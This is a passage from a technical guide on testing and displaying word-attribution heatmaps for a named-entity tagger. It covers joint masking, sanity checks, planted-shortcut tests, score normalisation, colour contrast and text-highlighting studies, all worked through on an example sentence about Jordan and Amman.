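Occlusion computes its scores by masking one token at a time, so repeating that will always reproduce the scores and can't test them. A test has to mask several words together.

In the treaty sentence, "treaty" scores 0.9 and the two pieces of "Amman" score 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 1.6. But masking both words lowers the margin by 2.2, from 1.2 to −1.0, and changes the label from place to person. The table compares the actual margins with those predicted by adding the scores. It assumes that masking both pieces of "Amman" together lowers the margin by 0.7, the sum of their scores.

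| Masked words | Predicted margin | Actual margin | Label of "Jordan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| treaty | 0.3 | 0.3 | place |
| Amman | 0.5 | 0.5 | place |
| Jordan, treaty | −0.5 | 0.2 | place |
| treaty, Amman | −0.4 | −1.0 | person |

"Treaty" and "Amman" are partly redundant. When one is removed, the other still suggests a country, so each looks less important than it is. A reader who considers them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the label would stay the same if both were removed. The separate scores for "Jordan" and "treaty" instead overstate their combined effect. Adding them counts the joint effect twice, which wrongly predicts that removing both words would flip the label.

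The table also shows a weakness in the occlusion ranking. Masking its top two words, "treaty" and "Jordan", lowers the margin by 1.0, but masking "treaty" and "Amman" lowers it by more than twice as much. Without this comparison, a comprehensiveness of 1.0 might have seemed reasonably good.

Changing the attribution method wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no pair of scores for "treaty" and "Amman" can match the drop from masking each word alone and also add up to the drop from masking both. If these words are the only two players, their Shapley values are 1.2 and 1.0, which add up to the correct joint drop of 2.2 but overstate the effect of masking either word alone.

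A developer can still measure how well addition works across many sets of words. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* masks random sets of sources, which may be sentences or single tokens, and adds up the scores of those left visible. It then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual output, which it calls the linear datamodeling score. For the four rows of the table the correlation is 0.8, but most of that comes from the single-word rows, and the scores put the two pairs in the wrong order. For occlusion, the random sets should therefore always contain more than one word.

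### The objection to masked text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured on masked text, which differs from the training text, and that difference alone may change the output. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They add that neither test has a known correct answer to compare against.

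Masking random words provides a baseline for how much the model reacts to strange text. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average drop in probability of 0.187 for LIME's top words and 0.058 for randomly ranked ones. The random drop includes some real loss of evidence, but the difference between the two is hard to attribute to the strangeness of masked text alone. The baseline is imperfect because hiding the main verb may disturb a sentence more than hiding "the". LIME may also have an advantage in this test because it computes its scores by hiding words.

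Another reply is to make masked text familiar to the model. ROAR, a procedure by Hooker and colleagues, retrains the model after removing the highest-scored features. This answers the objection, but it tests the retrained model, whereas the scores describe the original. The Finnish deletion test has the same weakness.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* suggests a more radical reply, although it doesn't present it as one. It defines a token as influential if removing it would substantially affect the output. Under that definition, the model's response to missing text is exactly what the scores should predict. However, a reader who sees "treaty" shaded dark will probably think the model used the word in the sentence as written.

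For a tagger, the most practical response is to repeat the test with ordinary words. If "Jordan" also gets the person label in "Jordan signed the letter in Boston", the flip doesn't depend on mask tokens. But "letter" and "Boston" also provide evidence, so it is worth trying several replacements.

### Randomising the model's weights

Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and leaves the text unchanged. If the scores describe what the model learned, they should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original.

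Plain gradients changed substantially when parts of the network were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same heatmaps however much of the network was random. Those heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. A text equivalent would be a method that shades every capitalised word. Its heatmaps would look convincing for named entities whatever the tagger had learned.

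With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of the scores by absolute size stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately. A token heatmap that shows only the size of each score could hide the same change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. If a method produces the same heatmaps for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, those heatmaps can't be showing the relationship between inputs and correct labels.

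To run the weight test on a tagger, you randomise the layer that assigns labels, then the layers below it, and recompute the scores for the same margin each time. The damaged tagger may no longer score B-LOC highest, but the margin has to stay the same for the comparison to be valid. A correlation over seven tokens is very noisy, so the result should be an average over many sentences.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because scores can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Occlusion will nearly always pass, since it computes its scores directly from the model's output. Failing is more informative, but whether a method fails can depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed, which removed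 the original reason for preferring one to the other.

### Planting a known cause

None of these tests establishes which words the model really used. Bastings and colleagues get around this by giving a text classifier a shortcut of their own:

1. They choose a rule, for example that one invented token always means "positive" and another always means "negative".
2. They copy some real examples, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to the rule. The training set grows by 20%.
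3. They train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, then test both on texts where only the rule determines the label.
4. They compute attribution scores for the model that learned the rule and check whether the planted tokens rank highest.

The third step makes the answer known. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the rule-based texts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points. Harder versions of the rule use two tokens that matter only together, or only in a certain order.

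Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the rule, where k is the number of planted tokens. The mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go to find them all. Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules, while a method often dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or the choice between raw scores and probabilities, could change the results significantly.

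For a tagger, the developer could take sentences with one-word names and insert one token that marks the name as a place or another that marks it as a person. After a tagger is trained on these sentences, a heatmap for the name should rank the inserted token first. The test evaluates the method more than any particular heatmap, because this tagger isn't the one in use. A rule that always holds is also much simpler than the evidence from "treaty". It would also be useful to test sentences with two inserted tokens that are each sufficient, since occlusion can miss both.

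### Testing whether heatmaps show the use of context

Sun and colleagues found a way to identify what caused a model's answer without retraining the model. They ask a language model a question, record its answer from memory, and then supply a passage that contradicts it. In one example, the passage moves a Welsh football club's headquarters from Newport to Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good heatmap should show this. A tagger may likewise label "Jordan" based on the sentence or on having seen the name many times in training.

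In the framework's four set-ups, the model gets a contradictory passage, an irrelevant one, two contradictory ones, or one of each. Sun and colleagues ran these set-ups with four datasets and five models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They compared occlusion, integrated gradients, the attention weights of one influential component (a "head") in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight searches all layers for the head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival, then uses that head's attention weights as scores.

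MechLight did best overall, and occlusion came second but was very unstable. One measure was how much the five highest scores in the supplied text reduced uncertainty about where the answer came from. With a single contradictory passage, occlusion typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty, MechLight 16.5%, and the other two methods about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% and occlusion 17.9%, so even the best method left about three quarters of the uncertainty.

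Integrated gradients was much better at finding the answer word. With one contradictory passage, its median reciprocal rank was 0.310, where a score of 1 means the answer ranked first. That was close to MechLight's 0.345 and well above occlusion's 0.175. So a method can find the right word within a passage and still be a poor guide to whether the model relied on that passage.

All four methods showed position bias when the input had two long passages. Occlusion and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, next to the question, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. Sun and colleagues caution that the cause could be the models, the methods or both. They also inspected cases where the model copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the five highest-scored tokens. For short passages, about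 a third of these heatmaps had their highest scores on punctuation or generic words such as "The".

The study also casts doubt on comprehensiveness. Attention was one of the weakest methods at showing which source Qwen2.5-7B used, yet it had the highest comprehensiveness in three of four comparisons, so a developer who ran only the masking test on that model would have chosen the wrong method. With Pythia-6.9B, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness in all four comparisons.

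The figures come from language models answering short factual questions, each with one dominant source, so they don't transfer directly to taggers. Position bias is easy to check, though, by comparing the scores for "Jordan signed the treaty in Amman" with those for "In Amman, Jordan signed the treaty". If moving "Amman" removes most of its score under integrated gradients, but masking it lowers the margin equally in both sentences, the bias more likely comes from the method than from the model.

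### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are easy to obtain because the model already computes them, but they may not explain its predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights could produce the same prediction. DeYoung and colleagues also point out that by the time a model applies attention, the vector at each position already contains information from other words. A high weight on the position of "Amman" may therefore partly reflect "treaty".

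Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation. The existence of other possible weights doesn't prove that the actual ones are uninformative.

Raw attention weights are a poor basis for a heatmap, but later results suggest that weights chosen or combined according to their effect on the output can be useful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* finds that averaging over all heads can be quite inaccurate. Its method instead learns how much to rely on each head by masking parts of training examples, and the resulting scores match those of methods that mask every new text. MechLight also succeeded with a selected head.

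### Which checks to run, and when

The weight test and the planted cause assess a method, so a developer can run them once for each type of tagger and again after changing the baseline or target. Both can also catch ordinary software errors, such as plotting a neighbouring token's scores.

Joint masking applies to an individual heatmap and needs few model runs. The treaty sentence has five words besides "Jordan", which make ten pairs. A thirty-word sentence has 406 such pairs, so it is more practical to test only pairs drawn from the five or six highest-scored words, plus some random pairs for comparison. This can miss two words that substitute for each other so well that both score near zero.

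If hiding two tokens together has a much larger effect than their scores suggest, the display should include a note about it. A line under the heatmap could read: "With both 'treaty' and 'Amman' hidden, the model labels 'Jordan' as a person."

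## Turning scores into shades

The treaty sentence has seven scores, from −0.5 for "signed" to 0.9 for "treaty", but the heatmap needs one intensity for each of its six words. On the scale used in this section, 0 means no colour, 1 is the darkest shade for a word that favours the place, and −1 is the darkest shade for a word that favours the person. To convert the scores to this scale, a developer merges the word pieces, decides how to handle negative scores, divides by a maximum and perhaps hides the smallest values. Each step, and the order of the steps, can change which words stand out.

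Most advice on these steps comes from tool documentation and work on image heatmaps. It is based more on reasoning and examples than on experiments with readers.

### Merging word pieces

"Am" has a score of 0.3 and "##man" has 0.4. For a word made of m pieces with scores a_i, the usual options are:

- sum: A = Σ a_i, which gives "Amman" 0.7
- mean: A = (1/m) Σ a_i, which gives 0.35
- largest value: A = the a_i furthest from zero, which gives 0.4

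With the sum, "Amman" comes just behind "Jordan" at 0.8. With either of the other two, "signed" has a stronger score in the opposite direction, so the verb would look like the more important clue.

Summing suits methods whose scores add up to a meaningful total, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, because it preserves that total. With occlusion, the developer can avoid merging scores by masking all the pieces of a word at once and recording a single drop. For "Amman" that drop is also 0.7, but only because the example assumes that the two pieces don't interact. A real tagger might still recognise the city from one piece when the other is hidden, and the separate scores would then understate the word's effect. Masking whole words also reduces the number of model runs for this sentence from eight to seven.

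The merging rule affects rare words most because they usually split into more pieces than common ones. Suppose a rare name has four pieces that score 0.2 each. The sum is 0.8, as high as "Jordan", while the mean and the largest value are both 0.2. If the pieces really contribute 0.8 between them, the sum is correct. But when scores can't be negative, as with the lengths of gradient vectors, the sum unfairly favours words with more pieces, because random noise never cancels out and each piece adds to the total. The mean is easier to defend for such scores, although it can hide a decisive piece, since four pieces with scores of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 also have a mean of 0.2. The largest value would keep the 0.8, but a word with more pieces has more chances of getting a high score from noise alone.

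Current tools use different rules. The *aggregation functions* in Inseq, a library for explaining models that generate text, merge tokens into spans using "absmax" by default, which picks the score furthest from zero and keeps its sign, so "Amman" would get 0.4. The library also offers plain "max", which is a poor choice for signed scores because it picks the weaker of two negative scores. For two pieces with −0.6 and −0.1, it returns −0.1.

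In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that shows which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output. The tool can merge tokens into words, sentences or paragraphs, and they chose to sum the token scores within each merged segment. They acknowledge that a long segment looks more important than its score implies because it covers more of the screen, and that sums over many tokens may mislead in the same way. They don't consider this a major problem, because in what they call an anecdotal evaluation, punctuation and other short segments did not get high scores and the important segments were still easy to spot. The experiment by Schuff and colleagues gives more reason for concern, since word length shifted participants' ratings of importance.

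SHAP's text plot can merge several words into one chunk. It does this mainly for explanations that don't divide the joint effect of neighbouring tokens between them. By default, the plot merges a group when its tokens' separate effects are below 1% of their joint effect.

Merging also matters for comparing methods. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* points out that LIME splits a text at spaces and punctuation while gradient methods use the model's own tokens, so their results are often not comparable. Merging the pieces first at least gives both heatmaps the same units.

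### Keeping or dropping the sign

The display can treat a negative score, such as the −0.5 of "signed", in several ways:

- keep the sign: A, so "signed" stays at −0.5
- show only the size: |A|, so it becomes 0.5
- show only support: max(A, 0), so it becomes 0

If the heatmap shows only the size of each score, "signed" gets a medium shade in the same colour as "treaty". A reader who wants to know why the model predicted "place" would think "signed" supported that label, when it is the main evidence against it. Hiding negative scores avoids that mistake but makes "signed" look as irrelevant as "the", so the reader can't see that the sentence contained any evidence for a person.

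For a margin between two labels, keeping the sign is nearly always right because it shows which label the score favours. This requires two colours and a legend that names both labels. Captum, a widely used attribution library, prints a legend with "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive" above the coloured text. For "Jordan", "Favours person" and "Favours place" would be clearer.

Some methods produce scores without a sign, such as the length of a gradient vector. The Learning Interpretability Tool shows these scores on a purple scale from 0 to 1, and signed scores on a red-to-green scale from −1 to 1. Dropping the sign is also reasonable when a developer only wants to know whether the tagger reacts at all to something, such as the full stop.

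If signs are dropped at all, this should happen only after the scores of a word's pieces are merged. Two pieces with scores of 0.6 and −0.5 add up to 0.1, so the word as a whole hardly matters. Dropping the signs first gives 1.1, which is higher than the score of any word in the treaty sentence.

A sign can also disappear earlier, when software reduces several numbers per token to one. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for images of barley grains, where an explanation has separate values for red, green and blue. Taking the mean or maximum of these values can still give a negative number, but taking the largest absolute value or the vector length never does. The paper's "max abs" drops the sign, while Inseq's similarly named "absmax" keeps it. Captum's text display keeps the sign,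 but its image display shows absolute values by default.

### Choosing the maximum

Normalisation divides every score by a number that will correspond to the darkest shade. The number can come from the sentence itself or from a whole collection of heatmaps:

- the sentence's own maximum: shade = A / (largest |A| in the sentence)
- a fixed range for the dataset: shade = A / (largest |A| in the dataset)
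- a clipped percentile: shade = A / P, where 99% of the absolute scores in the dataset are at most P, and anything beyond −1 or 1 becomes −1 or 1

The table shows all three applied to the treaty sentence, with the scores for the pieces of "Amman" added together. In the invented dataset, the largest score is 3.0 and the 99th percentile is 1.5. The last row shows the highest-scoring word from a second sentence, in which no word affects the margin much.

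| Word | Score | Own maximum | Dataset maximum (3.0) | 99th percentile (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| signed | −0.5 | −0.56 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| the | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| treaty | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| in | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Amman | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Top word of the second sentence | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

All three methods keep the words in the treaty sentence in the same order and the same proportions, but they differ in how that sentence compares with others. Under the first method, the second sentence has a word as dark as "treaty", although masking that word moves the margin only a tenth as much. If every score in the second sentence were a tenth of the corresponding score in the first, this method would make the two heatmaps look identical.

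*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of image heatmap after scaling the values in each to the same vector length, on the grounds that multiplying all the values by a constant doesn't change the picture. This is true when each heatmap's colour range is based on its own values, but the picture then doesn't show how strong the scores were.

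Tětková and colleagues argue that the size of a score should be comparable between images explained by the same method, and that scaling each image separately makes the highest value in every image look equally important. They therefore scale a whole set of explanations by one value, using the 99th percentile instead of the maximum to limit the effect of outliers. They base their argument on example images of grains, so it doesn't establish how much separate scaling misleads people reading heatmaps of text.

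When the range is fixed to the dataset maximum, "treaty" and "Jordan" differ by only 0.03 of the scale and both look pale, so a reader may have trouble telling which is stronger. If readers judge a shade mainly against its neighbours, they may also not notice that the whole sentence is paler than one they saw a minute ago.

Scaling by the sentence's own maximum works for a single heatmap in an article or a bug report, if the caption gives the highest score as a number. The clipped percentile is the better default for an interface where people move between sentences. The developer computes it once from a sample of heatmaps and then keeps it fixed, so that a shade means the same thing from week to week. A new tagger, attribution method or target score requires a new range.

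A nearly blank heatmap means that no single word had much effect, but two words that can replace each other may still matter a great deal together.

### Outliers

One extreme score can wash out all the other shades. If one sentence in the dataset contained a score of 30, the dataset maximum would rise from 3.0 to 30, and the scaled score for "treaty" would fall from 0.30 to 0.03. The 99th percentile would hardly move, because one score among thousands has little effect on it.

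Clipping has a drawback too, since it gives every score beyond the limit the same shade. With a limit of 1.5, a word scoring 3.0 and a word scoring 1.5 would both get a shade value of 1.00, although the first had twice the effect. The legend should therefore describe the darkest shade as "1.5 or more".

A percentile limits the effect of outliers only when there are many scores. An image has thousands of pixels, so a few extreme ones barely affect its 99th percentile. The treaty sentence has only six words, so if "Jordan" scored 4.5 and the others stayed the same, the 99th percentile would be 4.32, almost the same as the maximum. This uses the usual formula, which interpolates between neighbouring values.

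Captum's image display uses a different rule, which fails on short texts for a similar reason. It adds up the absolute values from smallest to largest until the sum reaches 98% of their total, then assigns the darkest shade to the last value added. The default of 2% for outliers is therefore a share of the total attribution, not of the pixels. In the example, the absolute scores total 6.7, with 4.5 from "Jordan" and 2.2 from the other five words. The sum reaches 98% only when "Jordan" is added, so the rule clips nothing.

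In a tagger's heatmap, the outlier is often the score of the labelled word, and capping the range at a percentile of the whole dataset's scores may not exclude it. Each heatmap has one labelled word, so in fifteen-word sentences about 7% of all scores belong to labelled words. If those are the highest scores, the 99th percentile will be one of them. The developer should leave labelled words out when computing the range and show their scores as numbers.

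Replacing scores with their ranks would remove outliers completely. Tětková and colleagues do something similar when they average heatmaps from several methods, whose scales differ widely. They transform each heatmap to a normal distribution with a mean of zero, which preserves the order of the values. This is useful for averaging but risky for display, because zero no longer means "no effect". In the treaty sentence, "in" ranks fourth of six, below the middle, so its small positive score would turn negative and the word would appear as evidence for a person.

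### Thresholds and top-k selection

Many displays leave the weakest words uncoloured. A threshold τ does this by size:

shade = 0 if |A| < τ

With τ at 0.15, "in" loses its faint tint and the other coloured words keep theirs. The second sentence goes blank because its highest score is 0.09. If the threshold is instead a share of the sentence's maximum, no sentence can go blank, and the word with 0.09 keeps the darkest shade.

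A high threshold exaggerates small differences between scores. If the threshold is 0.75, "Jordan" keeps its colour with a score of 0.8 but "Amman" loses it with 0.7, so a reader would think that only "Jordan" mattered.

A better starting point for the threshold is how much scores vary with arbitrary choices, such as the baseline. The developer can recompute some heatmaps with the padding token as the baseline instead of the mask token, and hide scores smaller than the typical change. A threshold is also useful for EXSEQREG, because its regression can give a small positive value to a feature whose removal changed nothing.

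Image tools can suppress much more of the input. The default settings in TruLens' *Visualization Methods* count only positive scores and set the threshold at the median, which fades about half of the image to 20% opacity. In the treaty sentence, equivalent settings would leave "treaty", "Jordan" and "Amman" fully visible and hide "signed" completely.

Top-k selection keeps the k words with the largest scores. It makes heatmaps tidy and fits a caption such as "the three words that mattered most". But it always selects k words, even in a sentence where none had much effect. It can also separate words that jointly affect the label. With k = 2, the heatmap would colour "treaty" and "Jordan" and leave out "Amman", even though hiding "treaty" and "Amman" together changes the label to a person.

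The selection has to come after merging. Among the seven tokens, the three furthest from zero are "treaty", "Jordan" and "signed", because "Am" and "##man" are each weaker than 0.5. Once they are merged, "Amman" ranks third among the six words. If the display keeps the sign, the selection should also use absolute size. Choosing the four highest scores, counting sign, would keep "in" (0.1) and drop "signed" (−0.5).

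Tenney and colleagues let the user adjust the intensity of the colours, either to emphasise the strongest segments or to increase contrast when the scores are spread out. A simple way to build such a control is to raise the size of each shade value to a power. With a power of 0.5, "in" goes from 0.11 to 0.33 while "treaty" stays at 1.00. This preserves the order of the sizes but changes their proportions, so a screenshot should include the setting.

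### Special tokens

Most models also receive tokens that aren't part of the text, such as markers for its start and end, and an attribution method can score these too. Suppose the end marker in the treaty sentence scored 1.8. If the software divides by the largest score and then hides the marker, "treaty" drops to 0.50 and the visible sentence has no dark word. If the software removes the marker first, "treaty" returns to 1.00, but the reader doesn't know that the strongest influence is missing.

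The second option is better if the marker's score appears in a line under the heatmap. Captum's text display instead keeps such markers in the sentence. When a marker's name is in angle brackets, it replaces the brackets with a leading hash sign and shades the result like a word. A reader who has learned that hash signs mark word pieces could easily mistake the marker for one.

With integrated gradients, the developer can avoid the problem by keeping the same markers in the baseline. An unchanged marker is at zero distance from the baseline, so its score is zero, and the other scores still add up to the full difference in the target score between the input and the baseline.

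### One range for all labels or one for each

A reader of a tagger's output may click on "Jordan" to see its heatmap, then click on "Amman". Suppose that in the heatmap for "Amman", the word itself scores 3.0 and "in" scores 1.2. The developer can scale the two heatmaps together or separately.

| | Score | One range for both labels | A range for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "treaty" in the heatmap for "Jordan" | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
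| "in" in the heatmap for "Amman" | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If each heatmap has its own colour range, "treaty" looks far more important to its label than "in" does to the other label, even though "treaty" had the smaller effect. A common range puts the two words in the right order, but it makes the whole heatmap for "Jordan" pale.

A common range only makes sense if all the scores have the same unit, so it shouldn't cover margins for some labels and probabilities for others. Margins have the same unit for all labels, because increasing any margin by 0.9 multiplies the ratio between its two labels' probabilities by about 2.5.

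Scores in the same units can still differ in how much they matter to a label. "Jordan" has a margin of 1.2, and "treaty" accounts for three quarters of it. If the margin for "Amman" were 6.0, "in" would account for only a fifth. A developer who wants to show how close a label came to changing could divide each score by the margin, which gives 0.75 and 0.20. But when the margin is close to zero, even tiny scores get the darkest shade.

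The sample used to set a dataset range should contain the kind of heatmap that readers will see. Most words in ordinary text aren't names, so if the sample contains a heatmap for every token, most of the heatmaps explain the label O. The percentile then mainly reflects how strongly words support O over the other labels, and those scores may be quite different from the typical scores for names.

When an explanation covers several outputs, SHAP offers two colour ranges in one display but doesn't label them. In a third-party copy of its plotting code on Hugging Face, hovering over an output's name shows a heatmap on a range shared by all outputs, and clicking the name switches to a range scaled to that output alone. The same word can therefore become much darker after a click even though its score hasn't changed. For a tagger, the two views would be useful if each had a visible label.

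### What display tools do by default

The defaults of common tools produce very different heatmaps from the same scores. Captum's text display clips scores to the range from −1 to 1 without normalising them, so it gives 4.5 and 1.0 the same colour. The default range for text is also −1 to 1 in DIANNA, another explanation library, and in Treescope's *text_on_color*, which puts a coloured background behind text.

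According to the copied code, SHAP scales a text plotted alone by its own largest absolute score, but plots several texts on a common range. Inseq also uses the largest score among all the examples shown together. The table shows the shade each tool would give "treaty" and the top word of the second sentence if the tool received the merged scores unchanged.

| Tool | Default for the darkest shade | "treaty" (0.9) | Second sentence (0.09) |
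|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, DIANNA, Treescope | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| SHAP, one text at a time | largest score in that text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SHAP or Inseq, both texts together | largest score in either text | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A fixed range of 1 suits the treaty sentence only by chance, since it isn't based on any particular tagger's scores. If most scores are around 3, nearly every word will be at full strength. If the target is a probability, whose changes can't exceed 1 and are often tiny, most heatmaps will be almost white. Captum's text display gives no warning in either case. Its image display warns when the value it divides by is below 0.00001, which would catch a broken explanation but not a weak one like the second sentence's.

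Captum's text display also gives evidence against a label a paler setting than equally strong evidence for it. A score of 0.9 gets a lightness of 55%, while a score of −0.9 gets 64%. How this looks depends on the two colours as well, but a developer who wants the same lightness for both has to change the code.

Setting a range by hand can change the colours or fail to fix the range. In Treescope, a developer who wants −3 to 3 should set only the maximum, because the minimum then defaults to −3. Setting the minimum too switches the default colours to a one-directional scale, which no longer separates support from opposition. SHAP's cmax setting is the largest absolute value on the colour scale, but in the copied code, a call that plots several texts for one output overwrites it with the largest value in those texts. To keep a dataset range, the developer has to plot the texts one at a time.

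Some software normalises the scores before passing them to a display. AllenNLP's *saliency interpreter*, for example, returns normalised values for each token. A developer who needs a range for the whole dataset must use the unnormalised scores, because the normalised values don't show whether the strongest word in a sentence scored 0.9 or 0.09.

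## Choosing colours, marks and layout

After scaling, every word in the treaty sentence has a shade value between −1 and 1, and the developer has to choose colours for these values. Most tools already colour the names that the tagger found. The display also needs room for more than one heatmap, since every label has its own.

Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments with marked-up text that involved no model. The two user studies of attribution displays described below used text-generating models, not taggers.

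### One colour or two

A one-colour scale runs from white to a strong colour, such as blue. It suits scores that can't be negative, like the lengths of gradient vectors, because zero means no effect and larger values mean a stronger effect. A margin between two labels, which can be positive or negative, needs two colours that meet at white, such as blue for words that favour the place label and red for words that favour the person label.

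White has to mean exactly zero. Plotting software often stretches a colour scale from the lowest value to the highest, which in the treaty sentence would be from −0.5 to 0.9. White would then fall at the midpoint, 0.2, and "the" (0.0) and "in" (0.1) would get a faint red tint, as if they were evidence for a person. A one-colour scale stretched the same way would leave "signed" white, although it is the only evidence for a person, and give "the" more than a third of the full colour.

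On a white page, readers tend to expect darker shades to mean higher values. A two-colour scale should therefore darken equally fast on both sides of zero, so that −0.5 looks as strong as 0.5. This expectation is harder to satisfy on a dark screen, because the darkest words would blend into the background, so the legend has to show whether dark or light shades mean stronger values.

A colour scale is perceptually uniform if equal differences in score look like equal differences in colour. Mixing more and more of a pure colour into white doesn't achieve this, and it can make the text hard to read.

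### Keeping the text readable

W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, a guide from the organisation that sets web standards, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a range from 0 for black to 1 for white. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula as a weighted sum:

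L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

The letters stand for the amounts of red, green and blue light, which the software first has to calculate from the screen's colour values. Pure red has a luminance of 0.2126 and pure blue 0.0722, so for black text the ratios are:

- on pure red: (0.2126 + 0.05) / (0 + 0.05) = 5.3
- on pure blue: (0.0722 + 0.05) / (0 + 0.05) = 2.4

Black text meets W3C's minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 on red but not on blue, where it also falls short of the 3 to 1 minimum for large text. W3C derived the 4.5 by taking the 3 to 1 ratio that older standards set for people with normal vision and multiplying it by 1.5, because people with 20/40 vision lose contrast sensitivity by about that factor.

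The table shows how lightness changes between white and the pure colours. Lightness is the L* value in CIELAB, a colour space designed to approximate perceived differences. L* is 0 for black and 100 for white.

| Pure colour mixed into white | Blue: lightness | Blue: contrast with black text | Red: lightness | Red: contrast with black text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 21.0 | 100 | 21.0 |
| 25% | 79 | 12.1 | 83 | 13.5 |
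| 50% | 59 | 6.4 | 68 | 8.6 |
| 75% | 41 | 3.4 | 57 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 32 | 2.4 | 53 | 5.3 |

The first quarter of the red scale lowers lightness by 17 points and the last quarter by only 4, so readers could easily tell a score of 0.25 from zero but might not see the difference between 0.75 and 1.00. Blue is also darker than red at every step, which would make evidence for the place look stronger than equal evidence for the person.

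A simple fix is to end both colour scales before they reach pure red and pure blue. A mixture with 60% red and one with 45% blue have almost the same luminance, and black text has a contrast of about 7.3 to 1 on either. Ending the scales there leaves a narrower range of shades. Switching to white text on the darkest words would keep the full range of blue, with a contrast of 8.6 to 1 on pure blue, but white on pure red only reaches 4.0 to 1. The switch would also make neighbouring words with nearly the same score look very different.

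#### Colour-vision deficiency

The contrast formula also mostly works for people with a colour-vision deficiency, because it depends on lightness and hardly at all on hue. The one exception W3C names is red against black for people with protanopia, who lack the cones most sensitive to red light. They may find black text on pure red hard to read despite its contrast ratio of 5.3. This is another reason to use a paler red.

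Some people may not be able to tell the two ends of a colour scale apart, even when the text is readable. The red-to-green scale in the Learning Interpretability Tool is a poor choice for signed scores, because the most common forms of colour blindness make red and green look alike. A scale from blue to red or orange is safer.

The two ends of the colour scale should be equally dark, but in a black-and-white printout this makes "signed", which has a negative score, look like evidence for the place label. A small minus sign beside each word with a negative score lets every reader see the difference.

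### Other ways to mark a word

Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*, tested nine common ways of marking words, alone and in pairs. One of their motives was that text tools often use such marks for named entities. Johnson, in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*, a course presentation about the paper, describes three online experiments:

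- 45 people searched a text of 673 words for the 20 that had a mark, and tried to find as many as possible before the time ran out. Each person did three trials with every technique.
- 30 people saw texts in which 20 words had one mark, 20 had another and 20 had both. They had to pick only the words with the first mark alone. The experiment covered all 72 ordered pairs of techniques.
- 24 people saw the same kind of text but had to pick only the words with both marks, for all 36 pairs.

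A larger font made words easier to find than any other single mark. Borders and coloured backgrounds also worked well, while italics and wider letter spacing worked poorly, perhaps because ordinary text already contains slanted strokes and gaps. Some pairs of marks interfered with each other significantly. Words with two marks were usually no easier to find than words with one. Underlining with wider letter spacing was the only pair that worked better than either mark alone.

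Strobelt and colleagues tested marks that were either present or absent, and didn't test whether readers could judge degrees of a mark. A heatmap has to show how much each word contributed, so their ranking is more useful for choosing how to mark the words the tagger labelled.

#### Font size

*Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people compare degrees of font size, in 12 experiments with 301 online participants. In most tasks, participants saw a cloud of words in different sizes and chose which of two darker grey words had the larger font. The instructions explained the difference between font size and the space a word takes up.

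People judged which of two words was in the larger font with average accuracy near or above 90% in the two main experiments on word length. They made more mistakes when the word in the smaller font was longer, mostly when the font sizes were close, such as 20 and 21 pixels. When two made-up words had the same font size, participants picked the longer one as larger 59% of the time. They picked words with tall letters such as "h" and "g" over words without them 67% of the time.

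Two further experiments separated a word's width from its number of letters. The bias still appeared with eight-letter words that differed in width, but not with words of equal width that differed by three letters. Width therefore seems to matter more than the number of letters, although few pairs of English words allow a strong test.

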